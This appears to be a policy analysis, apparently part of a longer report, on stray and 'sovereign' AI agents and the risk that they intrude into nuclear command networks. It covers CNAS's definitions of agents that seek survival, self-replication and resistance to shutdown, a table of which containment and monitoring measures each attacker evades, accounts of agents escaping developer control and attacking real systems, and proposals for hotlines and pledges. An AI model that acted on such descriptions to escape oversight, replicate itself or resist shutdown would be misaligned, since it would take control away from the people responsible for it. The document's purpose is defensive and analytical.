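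Members of Congress have made many demands but passed fewer laws. In November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the chairman of the White House task force on superintelligence, asking for strict security standards for autonomous agents and faster deployment of defensive AI. They argued that the country could not rely on individual companies to solve the problem, according to Boursorama's *Des sénateurs américains avertissent la Maison Blanche*. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Mehta (2026) also found deep flaws in developers' security and in how governments oversee them.

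### The report on "sovereign" agents

In autumn 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. The paper distinguishes "persistent" agents, which operate outside human control but pursue a fixed goal, from "sovereign" agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. CNAS classifies the agents that escaped that summer as persistent.

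*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, gives the most detailed public account of the definitions of minimal and expanded sovereignty. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep itself hosted on some computer and change its own goals. Expanded sovereignty adds five abilities: acquiring resources, spreading copies, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. The minimal definition is broader than the self-sustaining agent that Qu and colleagues describe, because an agent running on stolen computers could qualify without earning anything.

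CNAS thinks sovereign agents will be possible soon, if they are not already. Hyperdimensional considers it plausible that today's best models have the necessary abilities. There is little evidence, however, that anyone has built one. Digi24 mentions Conway, a platform launched in February 2026 whose developers said they had created an AI that could obtain its own resources, reproduce and evolve without human help. CNAS describes the agents of that time as limited, though considerably improved.

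The report makes eight recommendations, several of which bear on national security systems:

- Developers and government agencies should test for sovereign agents, and build secure environments in which to study them.
- New laws should strengthen security at points such an agent would have to pass, including identity checks and payment systems.
- A group of companies and public bodies should work together against sovereign agents, on the model of the Conficker Working Group, which fought a computer worm in 2009.
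- The United States should lead international efforts to limit the release of models with downloadable weights.
- Congress should make those who release sovereign agents liable for the harm.

Payment and identity checks would make it harder for an agent to earn money and rent computers. They would do little against one that steals computing power, which is why the group modelled on Conficker matters more. Its job would be to keep the removal rate $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ above the rate $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ at which copies start new ones. A population that begins at $N_0$ grows or shrinks roughly as

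$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{(\lambda_{\text{spawn}}-\lambda_{\text{takedown}})\,t}.$$

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 copies, and on average each makes a new one every ten days and survives for 20 days. The population would double about every two weeks. If the group cut the average survival to five days, the population would halve about every week, but it would still take about six and a half weeks to fall to one copy. Even a successful clean-up could therefore be too slow for a government that had just found a copy in its command network.

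Conficker was also easier to counter than a sovereign agent would be. The worm depended on instructions from its makers, so defenders could do a lot of good by cutting it off from them. A sovereign agent would make its own decisions, so defenders would have to find the computers running its model, and some of those might be in countries that refused to help.

Liability would work best on companies with money and a reputation to lose. It would give them a reason to pay for monitoring even when their rivals don't. It would not deter a foreign intelligence service, and it might be hard to apply if an agent became sovereign by accident, since a court would have to decide who had released it.

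CNAS also wants the United States to prepare in case prevention fails. For nuclear forces, that means the operators' own safeguards must work even if everyone else's fail.

### Attackers that these measures would miss

The measures differ a great deal in which attackers they could stop:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Attacker it could stop | Attacker it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
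| Offline training and tests | In use at OpenAI; Anthropic has suspended live access in evaluations | A developer's own agent that oversteps a test | Anyone attacking from outside the developer |
| Control Room | In use for OpenAI's research | The same agent, if monitors notice it in time | An agent running on other computers |
| Limited access to Mythos | In force | A criminal with no comparable model | A state with its own model |
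| Vetting before release | Voluntary, with unpublished tests | A customer who would misuse a dangerous model | An agent that escapes before release |
| Directive on foreign users | Eased within three weeks | A foreign user of two Anthropic models | A user of any other model |
| Reports of control incidents | Voluntary | None directly, but they help to identify stray agents | A state, which would not report itself |
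| Payment and identity checks | Proposed by CNAS | An agent that pays its own way | An agent with a sponsor or stolen computers |

Most of these controls don't work for models with downloadable weights. After release, a developer can't recall the model, or monitor or stop copies running on other people's computers. Some downloadable models may be as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of 2027.

An attack on Taiwan's government from 1 to 4 July 2026 shows that AI companies' safeguards may do little to stop an attacker who uses freely available software. Suspected Chinese operatives used two such agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, and gave each agent a target and a method. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI & Quantum Computing* reports that the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attack also affected a nuclear safety agency and at least seven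 energy companies. The Israeli security firm Dream, which revealed the attack, called it "near-autonomous". Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and nothing suggests that the agents reached a reactor's controls. But nobody could have withdrawn the agent software, though a company might have been able to cut off access to the models it used if the company hosted them.

States that build their own agents are harder still to stop. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has models comparable to the best American ones at hacking or will have them in slightly less than a year. Limits on foreign access might delay China by some months, and North Korea perhaps longer if it can't get a capable model elsewhere. The delay would be useful if nuclear operators used it to fix known flaws.

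The American government is also a customer for such agents. Its cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to promote AI agents for defending and disrupting networks. ECHOTRIBBLE, the agent the Army is seeking, would be designed so that no company could monitor it. The government could forbid it to enter foreign nuclear command systems, which would at least reduce the chance of an American agent straying into one. Other countries could not see that order, so they would have to judge the agent by where they found it.

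## What could international agreements achieve?

A government can order its AI agents to stay out of foreign nuclear networks, but the order reassures other governments only if they know about it and have some reason to believe it. An international agreement could help with both. No nuclear-armed states have publicly agreed to keep out of one another's nuclear command systems, though several have made the separate promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

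### Promises of human control

Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions are fairly new. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he was at the White House in mid-2021 and suggested ruling out AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon staff found the idea strange. The United States made the promise in 2022, and Britain and France adopted versions of it a few months later. On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called this a valuable first step, and McGuire pointed out that China rarely makes any commitment on nuclear policy.

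The promises differ in scope. The American policy of 2022 and the British and French ones cover all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision, which include assessing a warning of attack. The 2024 statement by the United States and China covers only the decision itself. Either country could let software assess a warning without human review and still keep that promise, as long as a person then decided what to do.

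The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards. These include checks that an order comes from someone authorised to give it, and the requirement for human action to carry out the president's decision. This addresses the problem of intruders more directly than the statement with China does. But the provision is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and it binds no other country.

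The widest attempt so far is a UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December. In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they would maintain it. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea all voted against. Every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

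Three countries with human-control policies of their own voted against the resolution, but their votes are poor evidence that they want machines to launch missiles. The resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which nuclear-armed states rarely accept, and it covers all of NC3, not only the decision to launch. The United States also dislikes UN rules on AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States warned of a "global governance regime" when explaining its vote against a companion resolution on military AI. It had voted for a similar text a year earlier.

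The Assembly mentioned "exploitation or intrusion" among its concerns, but as a weakness of AI that a state has installed in its own nuclear systems. The resolution doesn't address an AI agent that breaks in from outside.

The nuclear-armed states have shown little more interest in international agreements since then. When UN members met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, the United States stayed away and Russia opposed any binding measure (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*).

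It is unclear what Presidents Trump and Xi agreed about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency. In that account, Xi proposed to Trump that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control, but the proposal doesn't mention the military.

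If Bessent is right, the new promise is broader than the 2024 one, because it covers conventional war as well. It may also be weaker, since an officer who approves whatever the software recommends is "involved" in the decision without controlling it.

Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that day. The three reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The declaration included no specific steps for carrying it out, and EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) describes its language as general. Still, the agreement to talk gives officials from all three countries an occasion to raise intrusions if they choose to.

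### Why a person in control can still be deceived

A promise of human control rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it doesn't prevent a person from launching because of false information. In the spring of 2026, people were in charge of every step of the American operation against a Chinese ship, yet they began it because of a false report. Klare notes that many experts, including former military officials, fear false or corrupted data "poisoning" nuclear decisions. An intruder who did this would not violate any promise of human control, because the president would still have full control of the weapons.

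Promises of human control may still help indirectly. A government that fears for its communications may be tempted to automate retaliation or let junior commanders decide, as some teams did in the war game about hacked nuclear command. The promises make automation harder to justify and keep someone in place who might notice that an attack looks wrong.

States could also make commitments about the information they use to judge whether they are under attack. For example, they could promise never to act on a warning that had passed through only one network, or to keep at least one confirmation method that shares no software with the others. Outsiders couldn't fully verify these commitments, but a government could describe its arrangements in general terms without revealing much, and the UN resolution already invites nuclear-armed states to explain how they maintain control.

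### A pledge not to hack nuclear command

More directly, states could promise to stay out of one another's NC3, as Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021), a joint study by American and Chinese experts for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, examined how intrusions into nuclear command could lead to inadvertent escalation and what the two governments could do about it, alone or together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for fail-safe reviews, has also called for "rules of the road" that would put nuclear command and early warning off limits to cyberattack.

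The drafters of such a pledge would first have to choose what it forbids. A ban on damaging or altering NC3 would leave states free to spy on it, so more of them might sign. But a victim who finds an intruder usually can't tell spying from preparation for an attack, so much of the danger would remain. A ban on any entry would remove that ambiguity, but intelligence agencies would have to give up some of their most valuable targets.

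#### Could anyone verify it?

Nobody can inspect a foreign intelligence agency to confirm that it isn't hacking. But victims do discover some intrusions, and a state that expects to be caught eventually may decide that cheating isn't worthwhile. This deterrent depends on intrusions being good evidence of cheating, and stray AI agents make them weaker evidence.

Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States is secretly breaking a pledge. Let $c$ be that chance. Let $u$ be the chance that China finds an apparently American intruder in a given year if the United States is cheating, and $k$ the chance if it is keeping its word. After finding one, China should put the chance of cheating at

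$$\frac{c\,u}{c\,u + (1-c)\,k}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $u$ is 20% and $k$ is 1%. One discovery then raises China's estimate from 10% to about 69%. If there is also a 10% chance each year that China finds a stray agent from an American company, whether or not the US government is cheating, $u$ becomes 28% and $k$ about 11%, and a discovery raises the estimate only to about 22%. China would be right to be slower to accuse the United States, but an American agency that was cheating could plausibly blame a company.

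That assumes China's leaders understand how common stray agents are. If they don't, a pledge might make a stray agent more dangerous, because they would see it as a broken promise as well as an intrusion.

A pledge could deal with both problems by making governments responsible for reporting intrusions. Each would promise not to order intrusions into NC3 and to notify the other as soon as it learned that an agent from its territory had got in. A government that knew about an intrusion and kept quiet would be in breach, even if it hadn't ordered the intrusion. In 2015 UN members endorsed a weaker voluntary norm, under which states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts against computers. That norm doesn't cover intrusions a state is unaware of, which is a large gap when developers take months to find out what their agents have done.

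The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for handling incidents that no leader ordered. The two countries signed it after years in which their ships had harassed and sometimes hit each other. It set rules for captains, and officers from the two navies met regularly to review what had gone wrong. They could argue about a collision without first settling whether either government had wanted it. Similar meetings about AI intrusions would be harder, because intrusions, unlike collisions, are often not obvious to both sides.

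#### Would states give up the intelligence?

A rival's nuclear network may hold the positions of its mobile missiles or early signs that the rival is preparing to attack. A state that plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons would be especially reluctant to give up this intelligence. The United States probably gains more than China from knowing where the other's missiles are, because it has more weapons able to strike them. A mutual pledge would therefore protect China more, as American officials know.

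The best reply is that the United States also has a lot to lose. It depends heavily on satellites, computers and long communication links, and both countries would suffer from a war that began with a misunderstanding. Spying on NC3 can sometimes reassure a country by showing that the other side hasn't raised its alert level. But countries can learn this in other ways, such as by satellite, without leaving a program inside the warning network that the network's owner might mistake for a weapon.

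This reply would probably not persuade an intelligence agency that already had good access. A narrower pledge not to tamper with early-warning systems or the links that carry launch orders looks more achievable. A government could take a similar step alone by requiring its president or prime minister to approve any operation that might touch a foreign nuclear system. This rule could prevent some accidents even if the other side didn't believe in it.

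#### Which networks would it cover?

Many satellites and networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A pledge not to attack any of them would put much of the enemy's military off limits in a conventional war, but excluding them would leave systems that nuclear warning depends on open to attack. The two sides would also have to tell each other which systems were protected, and a list of nuclear networks would help an attacker choose targets.

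In a 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them every January. They have kept up the exchange for decades, through several military crises. The lists cover reactors and fuel plants, which satellites can photograph, but neither country tells the other where its command networks are.

The Red Cross has been working on another approach, a "digital emblem" that would mark hospitals' computers as protected in wartime, much as a red cross marks an ambulance. A nuclear network could carry a similar mark. A state that intended to attack might use the mark to find its target, but a stray agent could learn from it that it has entered a system it must leave alone, which it usually doesn't know. Developers could train agents to stop when they see the mark and to report it. Even this might not be enough, since Anthropic found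 that only unambiguous evidence made Mythos 5 stop attacking real systems.

A less revealing version would mark only the outer edge of a military network, without showing whether anything nuclear was inside. That would protect more systems than necessary, but an intruder would learn very little from it. Nobody has tried it with nuclear forces, and it would not stop an enemy that wanted to get in. It might still be worth testing, because it requires no trust between governments and costs little.

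### Hotlines and the new incident channel

If an agent gets into a nuclear network, the governments involved will need to talk. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It has always carried written messages, which translators can check and leaders can reread. The two countries later added centres for exchanging routine notices about missiles, and in 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use these for serious computer incidents as well. In 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia about interference in the US election.

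The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement between the US and the Soviet Union fits this problem surprisingly well. Under it, a country that detects signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications must notify the other immediately if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement is binding, has no expiry date and now applies to Russia. A Russian officer who found an AI agent in a warning network would therefore have an agreed reason to contact Washington before drawing conclusions. It is uncertain whether Moscow would do so if the two countries were close to war.

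The United States and China have nothing comparable, although they have telephone links between their leaders and their defence ministries. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that it came out of discussions about a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. An intrusion into NC3 would qualify. The channel's usefulness will depend partly on whether someone with authority answers it at night and whether the company whose agent has escaped knows which official to call.

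The other side may also refuse to answer a working hotline. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, passing near missile fields in Montana. After an American fighter shot it down, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

The balloon is quite a close parallel to a stray AI agent. China said that a civilian research airship had blown off course, and expressed regret. Washington didn't believe it, partly because China offered this explanation only after the Pentagon announced the discovery. Months later the Pentagon said that the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the United States. The Americans were probably right that it was built for spying, but the two governments never agreed on what it had been doing there.

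CATALINK, a proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), is meant for crises in which ordinary communications have failed or leaders no longer trust them. IST staff describe its purpose as preventing conflict by building "a resilient global communications system". Each leader would have a simple device for sending short encrypted messages. The network carrying them could switch between radio frequencies and routes, so it would still work if one link failed. The designs would be public so that every country could check them for backdoors.

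Existing hotlines mostly connect two countries, whereas CATALINK could connect all nine nuclear-armed states, which would help if a third country's agent had caused the trouble. Because the device does so little, it needs little software, and engineers might be able to prove that software correct. Persuading leaders to rely on it is harder. A president who receives a message from an enemy in the middle of a crisis may suspect a trick even if the encryption shows who sent it.

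### What would a government have to say?

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company enters a Chinese early-warning network during a dispute over Taiwan, and the company finds out before China does. Washington would have to decide quickly what to tell Beijing. The suggested times below show why one message wouldn't be enough.

| When | What Washington would tell Beijing | Evidence it could offer |
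|---|---|---|
| Within an hour of learning of it | Which addresses the agent entered and when, that the company has halted it, and whom to call | Times that China can compare with its own records |
| Within a day | What task the agent had, what it copied or changed, and what programs it left behind | The agent's full log |
| Over the following weeks | How the agent got out and what the company has changed | Access to the company's engineers and records |

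Washington should send the first message before it has a full explanation. If it waits until it can answer every question, China might find the agent first, and the same facts will then sound like an excuse.

Early reporting can make a large difference. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered the intrusion. An innocent government that knew about the intrusion would report it before China noticed, say, 60% of the time. A guilty one would almost never do so, perhaps 3% of the time, because it would lose its access. An early report should then leave Beijing about 95% confident that nobody in Washington gave the order. If China found the agent before any report arrived, that confidence would fall from 50% to about 29%, and a denial would not raise it, since a guilty government would deny it too.

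If Washington wrote in its first message that the agent had entered a warning network, it would reveal that American intelligence knew which network that was. It could avoid this by giving only the addresses and times and letting China work out what they belonged to. A written description of what to search for would also be much better than a program to remove whatever the agent had left behind. No sensible officer would run American software on a Chinese warning system, and the offer alone would look suspicious.

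The log is the best evidence, because China could check parts of it without trusting anyone. If the log showed the agent opening a file at 14:07, the Chinese network should have a record of the same event. To show that nobody had rewritten the log, the company could deposit a short digital fingerprint of its records with a neutral body every day, since changing even one line would change the fingerprint.

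A fingerprint can show that a record hasn't changed since the company deposited it, but not that the record is complete. It also can't show who was behind the customer account that gave the agent its task. A spy agency could use an ordinary company's AI agent and give it instructions that looked harmless. The Chinese government would want to know who the customer was, and the company might be legally unable to say.

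Handing over the log would also have drawbacks for Washington. The log could contain a customer's private data or reveal flaws in American software. It would also contain whatever the agent had copied from the Chinese network, so American officials would have to return that material and promise that they had not kept a copy, which they couldn't prove. A neutral group of experts could compare the two sides' records without giving either side all of the other's, but the governments would need to choose the experts before a crisis, because they would be unlikely to agree on them during one.

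All of this assumes that Washington knows about the intrusion. CNN reports that OpenAI did not learn until August that its agent had been active on an Australian government site in June. Even a hotline that delivers messages in seconds would not have helped during those two months. If China found the agent first and asked about it, Washington might have to admit that it didn't know but had ordered every American developer to search its records. That answer would reassure China much less than an early warning, but it would be better than a denial that later turned out to be false.

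No exchange of this kind could finish in the ten minutes or less that a president might have after a missile warning. It would have to come earlier, when the victim was deciding whether to raise its alert level or blame someone. Governments could improve their chances by sending each other invented notices a few times a year, clearly marked as drills, and measuring how long a useful reply took.

### What the AI companies asked of the Security Council

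On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for help with the problem of late and patchy information. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He wanted the tests to cover both misuse and loss of control, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

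Both men said their companies would slow down if safety required it. ABC News points out that both companies had released new models in the week since the men first called for a slower pace. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the companies chose to race. He has a point, but a company can propose a good policy for self-interested reasons. Incident reporting would be worth having even if the companies proposed it partly to avoid stricter rules.

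The reactions suggest how much of this could happen. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any global scheme to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that cooperation should focus on sharing good practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. The two governments are far apart on a global regulator but much closer on telling each other about dangerous incidents, and Trump and Xi agreed on their channel the same week.

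A reporting system open to every country would cover cases that a US–China channel would miss, such as a French company's agent in a Pakistani network. But a state that found an agent in its nuclear command, control and communications systems would be unlikely to want to tell every other government. The worldwide system would probably work best for ordinary incidents, from which investigators could learn how stray agents behave, while states reported nuclear cases through private channels.

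### Who is bound by what?

| Measure | Nuclear-armed states taking part | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of human control, 2022–2024 | United States, Britain, France, China | No |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025 | United States | A law, but only a statement of policy |
| UN resolution of December 2025 | None voted for it | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | None | Yes, for its 75 parties |
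| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | United States, Russia | Yes |
| Agreement not to attack nuclear installations, 1988 | India, Pakistan | Yes |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | United States, China | No known treaty |
| Pledge not to hack NC3 | None | Only proposed |

Israel and North Korea take part in none of these measures. Israel could hardly sign an agreement about its nuclear command without acknowledging that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea's absence may be more worrying, because the country has a small arsenal, a much stronger enemy and hackers who break into other countries' military networks. South Korea has communication lines to the North, but the North has often not answered them.

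Nuclear-armed states' binding agreements are decades old and were written with missiles, accidents and air raids in mind, while the promises that mention AI are all voluntary. Governments could narrow this gap without a new treaty among all nine states. The United States and Russia could confirm that "interference" in their 1971 agreement includes an intrusion by an AI agent, and the United States and China could copy that agreement's wording into the rules of their new channel. Trump and Xi should have a chance to discuss this at the G20 summit in Miami this month, where they expect to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
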